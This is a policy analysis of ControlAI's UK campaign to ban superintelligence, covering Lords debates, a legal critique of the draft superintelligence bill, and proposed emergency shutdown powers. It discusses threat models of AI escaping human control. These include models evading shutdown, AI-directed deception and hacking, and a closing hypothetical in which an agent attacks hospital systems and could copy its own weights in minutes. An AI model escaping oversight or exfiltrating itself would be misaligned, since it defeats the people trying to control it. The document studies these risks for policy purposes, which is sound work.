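In January 2026, signers used two short debates to raise the issue with ministers. In this kind of debate, a peer asks the government a question, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies, but there is no vote.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative signer of the pledge, opened the first debate on 8 January. He asked about a warning from the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, who had included loss of control over AI in his annual threat update the previous October, according to the House of Lords Library. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare and asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

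Nine of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister are on ControlAI's list, but they asked for different things. Lord Goldsmith also wanted a prohibition until someone knows how to control superintelligence, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Baroness Cass agreed with Fairfax, except that she feared there might be less than five years left to act. Baroness Kidron was more concerned about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Viscount Camrose wanted an agreed definition of human-level AI and common global standards. Most of the others asked for the regulation that Labour had promised.

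Baroness Harding, a Conservative who is not on the list, made perhaps the most practical suggestion. She asked for an inquiry into what AI ought to do, to be held before developers can build it. It would be similar to Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation, which sat from 1982 to 1984. That committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos older than 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only about two days.

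Lord Leong said for the government that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, for example when an employer uses it to choose staff. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signer, interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought a single AI bill would be very difficult. He did not respond directly to any of Fairfax's three requests.

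The second debate, on 29 January, was a better test because the question was about an international moratorium. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour signer who also thanked ControlAI, asked what plans the government had to propose one. He argued that states had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in times at least as turbulent. According to Parallel Parliament, five of the ten speakers before the minister supported international limits on developing superintelligence. They were all four speakers on ControlAI's list (Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford) and one of the six others, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger.

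Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, considered it unenforceable. He instead supported Harding's idea of an inquiry into the ethics, and asked the government to consult on regulating general AI, including whether to require companies by law to open their models to the AI Security Institute. Lord Markham, who gave the Conservatives' closing speech, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if Western countries stopped, and claimed that it would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme.

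Markham argued against a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed. His point about hiding is also doubtful for now, because large clusters of AI chips are easy to find, though better algorithms could change that.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, described the AI Security Institute's tests of more than 30 models and a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control. She said she could not speculate about legislation before the government announced it. She never said whether the government would seek a moratorium, and ended by arguing that Britain's ambition to lead in developing AI would do the most to keep the country safe.

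### From signatures to action

The two debates are the clearest evidence that some signers went on to act. Eleven of the 44 peers on the list spoke in them. Goldsmith, for example, became the 90th supporter in November 2025, and by December the Christian charity CARE (2025) had quoted his call for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. He repeated the call in the Lords in January.

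In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt urged Britain to lead the way during an AI summit in India in February. Browne (2026) argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that a prohibition was in every state's interest. In the Commons, Alex Sobel, another signer, proposed the shutdown amendment in March and introduced the bill to ban superintelligence in September. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of it.

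Most signers have done much less. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that resulted from ControlAI's briefings. Even if a different signer made each one, that would be 16% of the 125 signers.

The pledge's influence is also hard to judge. Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years, and Camrose had been the minister responsible for AI. All three might have spoken anyway. PauseAI had meanwhile gathered legislators' signatures for its own letter to Google DeepMind. But Baroness Browning and Goldsmith told the Lords that they were not experts, and Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for part of her speech. ControlAI probably organised members who already had some interest in the subject, and gave those who knew little about it enough confidence to speak.

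None of this had changed government policy by September. According to CARE, when the campaign passed 100 signers, the technology department replied that existing rules already regulated AI. Ministers gave much the same answer in both debates. The campaign has got backbenchers and peers to do what they can by themselves, but there is no sign yet that more signatures would persuade a minister.

### Canada, the United States and Germany

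By August 2026, ControlAI reported that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. In the United States, it says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. According to lgonza's more detailed breakdown, in roughly the first nine months it briefed 18 members of Congress, about 3% of the total, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, with little more than one full-time employee. Neither source gives a count of American signers.

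ControlAI's German campaign has barely begun, and its *Campaign Statement* has one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Signers ask for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, but the text names Canada as the country that should negotiate it, evidently because someone adapted the Canadian version and overlooked a word.

Canada is the most useful comparison because the campaign there calls for a prohibition. One employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, which led to several hearings on superintelligence, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers had signed by August. If they all sit in the federal parliament, which has 343 MPs and 105 senators, that is about 7% of its members, slightly more than the Westminster share. The ratio of signatures to lawmakers met seems lower than in Britain, at roughly 30% compared with 48.5%, as one would expect for a more demanding request.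 The true Canadian ratio is probably lower still, because the count of meetings is several months older than the count of signatures. Even so, the result suggests that ControlAI could have asked British legislators for a ban from the start and still found a respectable number of supporters, whose signatures would have meant more.

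## The UK bill to prohibit superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* on 8 September 2026. It gave supporters of the pledge a complete law to argue for. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the United Kingdom, with penalties up to life imprisonment. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the bill. Greenberg drafted government bills for many years and edits *Craies on Legislation*, a standard work on statutes.

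ControlAI had a complete text online by 22 May and made at least one small change before September. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* both quote the main definition with "capability", where the May text has "capabilities". Other clauses may have changed too, so some section numbers and errors in the May text may not match the bill that Sobel introduced.

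### A definition by effect

Section 3 defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system with human ability. It also has no compute threshold, so better algorithms would not loosen the ban the way they would loosen MIRI's compute cap.

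The wording could cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. In late 2026, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The department is part of the government, so a prosecutor could argue that an AI able to carry out a larger attack of this kind by itself can "render ineffective" a human authority. The case would then depend on how serious the damage to national security could be, which the bill gives no way to measure.

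Companies that want to build superintelligence would probably argue that their system will obey people and so cannot subvert anyone. Section 3 covers any system that "can" cause the damage, whatever its developer intends, which suggests that a system's good behaviour would not be a defence. The drafters should say so explicitly, because companies are most likely to defend themselves in court by promising that their system is safe.

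### Three kinds of precursor

Waiting until superintelligence exists would defeat the purpose of prohibiting it, so the bill also covers three kinds of precursor, treating each more strictly than the last.

| Precursor | What the bill names | What it does | Penalty for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Suppliers keep records and report suspicions | Civil penalty with no stated maximum |
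| Skill | Hacking, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving it | Fine that ministers would set later |
| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Nobody may pursue it | Life imprisonment, or 10% of a company's turnover |

The bill does not limit how much compute (the capacity of chips designed or set up mainly for AI) anyone can own or use. Under section 12, the Home Secretary could designate suppliers such as cloud companies, starting with those with a large market share. These suppliers would record who their customers were, how much compute each one received and what it was for, and send the government regular reports. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks must report suspected money laundering.

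The customer register is weakest at recording why customers use compute. Section 12 requires suppliers to report only what they already know, and a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents but often not why. An AI company's use of its own data centre could also be hard to track. The government could designate the company because it controls compute, and the company would then have to declare its total capacity, but the customer register has no obvious place to record its own use.

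A precursor skill is an ability that suggests an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. Section 5 names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- persuading or deceiving people into doing serious harm
- obtaining enough money or credit to acquire services, staff or equipment
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

The AI must be able to do these things independently, meaning any human involvement is nominal, directed by the system, or short of real control. Persuading someone merely to express an opinion does not count if European human rights law protects that expression.

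Section 13 would require AI developers to take precautions against materially improving these skills. They would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding a model for the forbidden abilities, and look for other abilities that could transfer, as skill in programming does to hacking. This last requirement is the hardest to meet. Filtering may work for a narrow subject such as how to make a virus more infectious, but it is difficult to see what a developer could remove from a programming model's training data to keep it from learning to find security holes.

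The procedure for making these rules is better. The Home Secretary would first have to give Parliament a written assessment explaining which threats the precautions address, why they should be adequate and why they go no further than necessary. The government would review the assessment at least every six months, which would make it harder to reuse an old list of precautions after the technology had changed.

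An accelerant is a research goal that would, if achieved, make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The bill names one, automated AI research and development, which covers everything from forming hypotheses to designing AI chips. Research counts as automated only if AI does a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy". Under section 6, an AI has material autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person specified or approved them before each material stage.

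### Intent and recklessness

The main offence, in section 7, is to intentionally carry out activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Section 9 separately prohibits intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligence.

Section 7(2) considerably widens the intentional offence by counting any work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. A security firm that trains an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, and report the weaknesses would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, because the same ability would work without permission. Section 7(3) rules out the defence that the work was beneficial. A hedge fund that improves a program that makes money autonomously would have a similar problem, because the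 bill sets no minimum amount for the financial skill.

On a literal reading of the bill, the people who run both firms could go to prison for life. Prosecutors would almost certainly not charge them, and a court might look for a narrower reading, but neither possibility would reassure a company's lawyer much. Section 7 also uses the term "material improvement" without defining it. Section 13 defines it as an improvement that an expert in testing AI would consider meaningful, but only for the purposes of that section.

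Recklessness matters more for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work has produced a material improvement in a precursor skill. A more capable general-purpose model is usually also better at hacking and persuasion, so most frontier developers would face this presumption. Their best defence would be to have followed the precautions under section 13. If they had not, the court could treat that as enough to prove recklessness unless they produced evidence to the contrary.

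This is a stricter test than English criminal law normally applies. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that defendants are reckless only if they were aware of the risk. Section 8 also covers people who failed to give the risk due consideration when a reasonable person with their expertise would have done so. This makes sense for a large AI company, because the drafters want to prevent companies from ignoring the danger, but life imprisonment seems excessive for a programmer who failed to consider the risk.

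### A London laboratory run partly by AI agents

A London company might have 30 employees and several hundred AI agents. The agents would read the latest results, choose which training methods to try, write the code and run the experiments overnight, and the human researchers would read a summary on Fridays.

Section 14, which prohibits accelerants, applies most directly. The agents have material autonomy because they choose the methods and nobody approves those methods beforehand. Friday's summary comes too late to count as approval. Prosecutors would need to show that the company did this intentionally, but not that its experiments had brought superintelligence closer. They could also charge the company under section 7, which treats work on an accelerant as facilitating superintelligence. If the experiments had made a model better at hacking, the presumption in section 8 would also support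 a charge of recklessness.

Renting chips in Texas would probably not exempt the company from the bill. Section 38 applies if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK, and the staff in London would still set up the agents and manage the project. A parent company in California that directed the work in London would also be liable. But if the researchers moved to California and ran everything from there, the bill would not apply. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and belongs to an American company, so it would be the most affected developer and one of the best placed to move.

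The company could stay within the law more easily by having an employee approve each batch of experiments before it ran. The agents would then lack material autonomy, even if the employee approved 300 proposals in ten minutes. Section 5 disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" when it defines the precursor skills, but section 6 has no such rule for automated research. Copying those words into section 6 would close much of this loophole. The drafters would also need to define a "material stage", because an agent can make thousands of small decisions between approvals.

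Section 6 describes an accelerant as the objective of "enabling" AI systems to do research, while section 14 punishes activities. A company that bought its agents from someone else could also argue that it was only using them and that the seller had done the enabling.

Section 6 is also too broad in places, because it is not limited to advanced AI. Section 2 defines an AI system as anything that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which includes many spam filters. Data scientists have long used software that tries many model designs and keeps the best one. A hospital team that used such software to improve a program for reading scans might be doing automated AI research under the bill's definition, and section 14 does not exempt it.

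### Penalties, inspectors and suspension notices

An individual who commits an offence under section 7, 9 or 14 could receive a life sentence. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Online Safety Act 2023 has the same two figures. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum fines would be:

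0.10 × £10 billion = £1 billion

0.05 × (£10 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £1.4 million a day

The daily fine would take a year to reach £500 million, a cost that a rich company might accept if it thought it was close to superintelligence. Forfeiture would probably deter it more, because after a conviction the court would have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved and normally order their destruction.

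Employees could be liable too. Section 22 treats anyone who takes part in the activities behind an offence as having committed it. To avoid liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who suspected that the work was prohibited but stayed would fail the second test. The judge would have to consider the engineer's rank and role only when deciding the sentence.

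That makes protection for people who report their employer especially important. Section 24 requires the Home Secretary to set up anonymous reporting channels and grant immunity from prosecution "under this Part". But section 24 is in Part 4, on enforcement, while the offences of developing superintelligence and pursuing accelerants are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the immunity might cover hiding documents from inspectors but not the offence the employee is reporting.

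Section 25 allows challenge inspections, which would be much easier to start than those in MIRI's draft agreement. The Home Secretary could send inspectors to the premises of a regulated company, or of anyone reasonably suspected of an offence under section 7 or 14. The bill does not require a warrant, though inspectors could not enter private homes. They could copy records and test the AI themselves.

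They could also forbid the company to watch the tests, so that it could not train its next model to pass them. This is sensible, but if the results became evidence in a criminal trial, the defence would need to examine them, and the bill has no procedure for that.

Under section 26, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity or stop using particular chips. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. A suspension notice has no maximum length and the bill provides no appeal, whereas an emergency direction under section 29 lasts at most six months before renewal. A company could still ask a court for judicial review, but the judge would mainly consider whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully, and might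 not reconsider the technical evidence.

Parts 2 and 3 bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not build a superintelligence either. Part 4 does not mention the Crown, and British courts normally assume that an Act does not bind the Crown unless Parliament makes this clear, so the government might be able to refuse an inspection of its own laboratories. The AI Security Institute would also have to comply with the duties in Part 3. It has no exemption, even though its testers may need to improve a model's hacking performance to find out how dangerous it could become.

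### A duty to seek a treaty

Part 5 is meant to address the objection that other countries would keep developing superintelligence. Under section 32, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement that bans superintelligence and restricts its precursors. The agreement should include inspections and measures to persuade other states to join. Under section 33, the UK would host or co-host a meeting of ministers on the subject at least every six months.

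British judges are very reluctant to tell ministers how to conduct foreign policy, so this duty would work mainly through publicity. The government would have to publish its negotiating objectives in its first annual report and describe its progress every year after that, so a minister who had done nothing would have to admit it in writing. The bill requires talks with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) but leaves talks with China to the minister's judgement, even though a treaty without China would not achieve the bill's aim.

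Section 34 would require the government, within six months of the bill becoming law, to prepare plans for the arrival of superintelligence, or of precursor skills at a dangerous level, anywhere in the world. The plans would coordinate the armed forces, police and intelligence services and keep essential services running. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee would see them in full, and the government would test them in an exercise every six months.

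The six-month period starts when the government first publishes the plans, but section 34 never requires it to publish them, only to give Parliament a summary. A reluctant minister could therefore argue that the first exercise was never due. Starting the period on the day the government completes the plans would solve the problem.

### What the text leaves to ministers

The bill would take effect three months after royal assent, but much of it would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations. A skill or an accelerant counts as a precursor only if it fits a description "specified in regulations". The Home Secretary must make regulations that name automated AI research, for example, but has no deadline. Until regulations are made, nobody could commit the offence that section 14 makes punishable by life imprisonment. A campaigner could ask a court to enforce the Home Secretary's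 duty, but adding a few words to section 6 could make automated AI research an accelerant from the start.

Ministers would also decide most of the details that a developer needs to know, including the required precautions and the fines for ignoring them. This would let ministers adapt the rules as the technology changes. However, a government opposed to the bill could keep it weak without repealing it, and a company could not tell from the text alone which training methods were still legal. The bill does not create a regulator, although section 31 would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public body.

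Parliament would have more control over some additions than others. Both Houses would have to approve new precursor skills. New resources would take effect unless either House voted against them, which rarely happens. The government could designate a supplier of compute by sending it a notice, but would need Parliament's approval to remove it from the register.

The May text also contains several wrong cross-references.

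| Where | What it cites | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6(3) | Subsection (3) | Subsection (2), on automated AI research |
| Section 6(5) | Subsection (5) | Subsection (4), on adding accelerants |
| Sections 18 and 25(2)(b) | Section 14(1) | Section 14, which has no subsections |
| Section 20 | Section 13(7) | Section 13(9), the offence of ignoring precautions |
| Section 25(2)(a) | Section 12(9) | Section 12(10), the duty to report suspicions |
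| Section 34(3) | Section 36 | Section 35, which defines "reporting period" |

Both errors in section 6 seem to come from a misplaced paragraph. The duty to name automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of the definition of an accelerant, where it makes no sense. If it were a separate subsection (2), the later subsections would each go up by one number and both references would be correct.

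Courts can correct an obvious slip in an Act, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Inco Europe* (2000), but they are more cautious when the Act creates crimes. The slip in section 20 is therefore the most serious, because that section provides the only penalty for ignoring the precautions. A parliamentary committee could correct every slip in the table in an afternoon. The empty definitions and the loophole for token approval would take longer to fix, and they are more likely to become law if Parliament is in a hurry.

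### From introduction to second reading

ControlAI published the bill by 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher about ten minutes to argue for a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and borrowed the Brexit campaign's slogan about taking back control, which may have appealed to MPs who care more about sovereignty than AI.

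The government had already refused its support, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Fifteen of them were former ministers. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour's John McDonnell and the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin among the signers, along with pledge supporters such as Lord Butler and Baroness Foster.

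The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's pledge, because it names a particular bill. The pledge had 93 signers at Westminster in May. About three-quarters as many people signed the letter, which is a good result for the campaign because the letter is a much bigger commitment. But even counting peers, the letter had fewer signers than the 100 MPs needed to force an end to debate.

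The Commons set the second reading for Friday 13 November. By late October, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed the bill twelfth of 28 for that day. Often only bills from MPs who won a place in the annual ballot get the chance to progress, according to Parallel Parliament. A bill introduced with a ten-minute speech does not get the same priority.

MPs almost certainly did not debate Sobel's bill on Friday 13 November. The first bill on the list, on housing and second homes, stalled at its second reading, and its sponsor said ministers had blocked it (ABC Money, *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading*, 2026). No Hansard record of the superintelligence bill from that day has been found, nor has a new date for its second reading.

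Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate on the risks of advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, which also suggests that MPs had not reached Sobel's bill. Lake planned to ask for limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful AI. Such a debate lets backbenchers question a minister at length but cannot advance a bill.

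### Lawyers' doubts and ControlAI's answers

Legal commentators have written more about the bill's prospects than about its clauses. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* did not expect the bill to get much further, but called it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK so far. The other Mondaq article pointed out that the bill defines superintelligence although nobody has agreed on a definition of AI itself. That is true, but a statute can supply its own definition, so the more serious problem is the breadth of section 2.

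*AI Judgment Day* also argued that the UK needs a global approach to emergency shutdown, because it could work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. The same reasoning applies to section 38, since a British ban would not stop an American company from building superintelligence in Texas.

ControlAI accepts that a national ban is not enough and describes the bill as a first step towards an international agreement. Miotti wrote that any ban in the American version must come with a policy of preventing superintelligence everywhere, starting with bilateral agreements. This is a fair answer on strategy, and Part 5 would put some of it into law. But the answer does not explain why an American or Chinese government would follow a country that has far fewer AI chips to give up.

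Miotti also says that a ban would not affect other AI development, including work for defence and economic competitiveness. The May text does not support this claim for the UK bill. Section 13 would restrict what ordinary general-purpose models could learn, and the security firm and the hedge fund would both have reason to worry. ControlAI does not seem to have replied publicly to criticism of particular clauses, perhaps because it has received so little.

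### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham was more receptive to the letter's request for international action. Later in September, he told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" for one set of global principles on advanced AI. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that the government had also threatened to legislate if AI developers did not give it full visibility of their new models.

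By early December, Burnham had proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for G20 leaders to agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
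- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute would propose technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

The Compact is much weaker than the agreement in section 32. It does not ban any kind of AI, and the announcement does not mention penalties or international inspectors. Yet Burnham warned mainly of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, which is almost exactly what sections 6 and 14 would prohibit. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the AI Security Institute told him that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

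Choosing the G20 brings the United States and China into the discussion, whereas section 33 focuses on Britain's intelligence allies. But the G20 makes decisions by consensus, and President Trump told the same UN meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control the technology. Burnham would probably have to weaken his guardrails further for the United States to sign.

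Burnham also declined to join a separate initiative led by Norway and Finland and supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada. The initiative was already a "coalition of the willing", which the September letter had asked for. The former minister Darren Jones called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and said he saw no reason to stay out. Burnham replied that his G20 plan would bring such efforts together.

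ControlAI's campaign may have had little to do with Burnham's change of emphasis. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the warning from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Even so, a government that fears self-improving AI and is considering targeted laws could use part of the bill without accepting a ban on superintelligence. Section 6 already contains a test for when people have lost control of AI research. With a rule against token approval, that test could become a licence condition for British laboratories.

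## Emergency shutdown powers

Several texts from 2026 would allow AI development to continue and give ministers only an emergency power, usually called a "kill switch", to shut down a dangerous system. ControlAI helped with the first of them, an amendment that Alex Sobel tabled on 18 March 2026, almost six months before he introduced the bill to prohibit superintelligence.

### What amendment NC12 would allow

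Sobel wanted to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates the security rules for data centres and for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

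- there is a security or operational compromise in one or more important computer systems
- an AI system caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life

The AI would not have to be superintelligent or out of control, so a criminal gang that used an ordinary chatbot to attack the electricity grid could trigger the shutdown power. But under the first condition, the minister would have to wait until a model had compromised something, even if government scientists discovered that it was about to attack the grid. The AI must also be one that people or essential services can already use, so a model that escaped from its developer's private tests might not count.

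The most useful part of the amendment covers preparation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular exercises. Without these preparations, a minister in a crisis might lose hours finding the right person to call. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and fix the cause before restarting.

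NC12 provides that regulations under clause 29 of the cyber bill "may" confer the power, so a government that disliked the idea could prevent the power from taking effect by never making the regulations.

NC12's safeguards are uneven. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The High Court could cancel some measures or award compensation, but only when the minister had closed premises or switched off systems because an operator was breaking the preparation rules. A company that received an ordinary shutdown order would have to rely on judicial review. The order would have no time limit, and the minister would not have to show that it was proportionate. NC12 makes it a crime to ignore the preparation rules but sets no penalty, and it does not expressly make it a crime to disobey a shutdown order.

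ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that NC12 defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law, as any AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". In the amendment, those words are part of a list of subjects that the minister would have to cover in a report to Parliament every six months. The list then adds "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", which makes superintelligence one example of a wider group, so the wording is hardly a legal definition. The shutdown power does not depend on the phrase, but the reports would make ministers discuss superintelligence in public twice a year, which is useful to a campaign.

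### From the Commons to the Lords

On 2 June, Sobel told MPs that Britain needed to plan for two types of national emergency, one involving AI and data centres and the other climate and nature (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). Two weeks later, the Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments. Sobel pointed out that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market and that the government can regulate data centres located in Britain (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)).

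MPs did not vote on NC12. They voted on three other amendments and rejected all three, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel voted with the government against two of them, according to Hansard (2026). One of those two lost by 258 votes to 151 despite support from both Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, so NC12 would almost certainly have failed too.

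The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the Lords. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which runs to 21 August, although press reports date it to September. The revision corrects several of NC12's weaknesses. Under it, an emergency could involve any AI system operating from a data centre, including one that its developer had not released. The preparation rules would apply to companies that deploy AI widely as well as to data centres, and breaking them could lead to two years in prison.

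The revision also added a subsection on penalties without updating three later cross-references to match the new numbering. After using "powers under subsection (6)", the minister must now tell companies about their right to go to the High Court, but subsection (6) contains only the penalties. Correcting the three cross-references would restore the safeguard.

Kidron also proposed a stricter amendment. Under her "red lines", the AI Security Institute would have to approve certain AI products before release, and their makers would have to show, among other things, that the products could not evade shutdown. This would deal with a dangerous model before an emergency, but current tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The rule would also apply only to AI products that count as "relevant digital services", and Kidron uses another amendment to ask whether chatbots count.

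The government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026)).

Ministers became a little more receptive in October. On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill, study the reporting of near misses and consider how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power and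 no obligation on AI developers. A week later the government tabled its own amendment, which is meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and leaves the details to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

These steps are much weaker than a shutdown power, though the government is generally willing to take strong powers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments to the same bill. According to Lord Holmes, some could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them.

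Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, where a single objection can block an amendment. Clement-Jones would therefore need a vote at a later stage, and no report of one had appeared by early December.

### A time limit in the superintelligence bill

Section 29 of Sobel's superintelligence bill (unrelated to clause 29 of the cyber bill) would let the Home Secretary issue an emergency direction to a company that had not broken the law.

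Under Sobel's bill, a direction would last at most six months unless the Home Secretary renewed it. NC12 and the Lords version have no such limit, so a minister could leave an order in place long after the emergency ended. Six months is still a long time to keep an expensive data centre idle. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the UK's general law on emergencies, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A similar limit would improve the Lords amendment, which has a better chance of becoming law than Sobel's bill because the government wants the cyber bill to pass.

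### One order, from alarm to shutdown

Suppose the Lords amendment and its regulations are in force, and an AI agent running in a data centre in Slough gets into the computers of several hospitals.

The hospitals' security staff would probably notice the intrusion first. Developers can miss such intrusions, as OpenAI did during the July attack on Hugging Face. Under the cyber bill, the hospitals would have 24 hours to report the incident to their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), but they might not know that AI was involved. Investigators would have to trace the intrusion to a particular model and then find out which building it was in, probably from the company that runs it.

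Another amendment that MPs debated in June would have required technical information about AI-related incidents to reach the AI Security Institute within 72 hours of a report. Even if it had passed, the institute could have waited a long time if everyone used the full period allowed:

24 + 72 = 96 hours, or four days

That would be Friday morning. People would move faster in a real crisis, but on Tuesday the minister could easily still lack reasonable grounds to believe that an AI was responsible.

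The minister would then have to choose between stopping one AI system and closing the whole data centre. Stopping one system should take minutes if the operator has practised it. Closing the data centre could do more damage than the attack, because it might also hold hospital records. Amazon and Microsoft supply 70 to 80% of the UK's public cloud market, according to a figure Labour MP Chi Onwurah quoted in the June debate, so a large site owned by either company could support many public services.

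An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot makes a similar point in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, so they need to be able to cut off one agent's access without affecting anything else. The regulations could require operators to build that ability. The amendment should also require the minister to choose the least damaging order that would work.

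If the model were running in Texas, there would be no British data centre to close. The Lords version might still help, because the minister could order the system's provider to shut it down. A provider with British staff and customers would have good reason to obey. If it refused, ministers could try to block British users from the service, but the agent could keep attacking from abroad. Ministers would have to ask Washington for help and disconnect the hospitals in the meantime.

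Copying is an even bigger problem. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16-bit precision, takes up 140 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief or the system itself could copy it in:

(140 × 8) ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes

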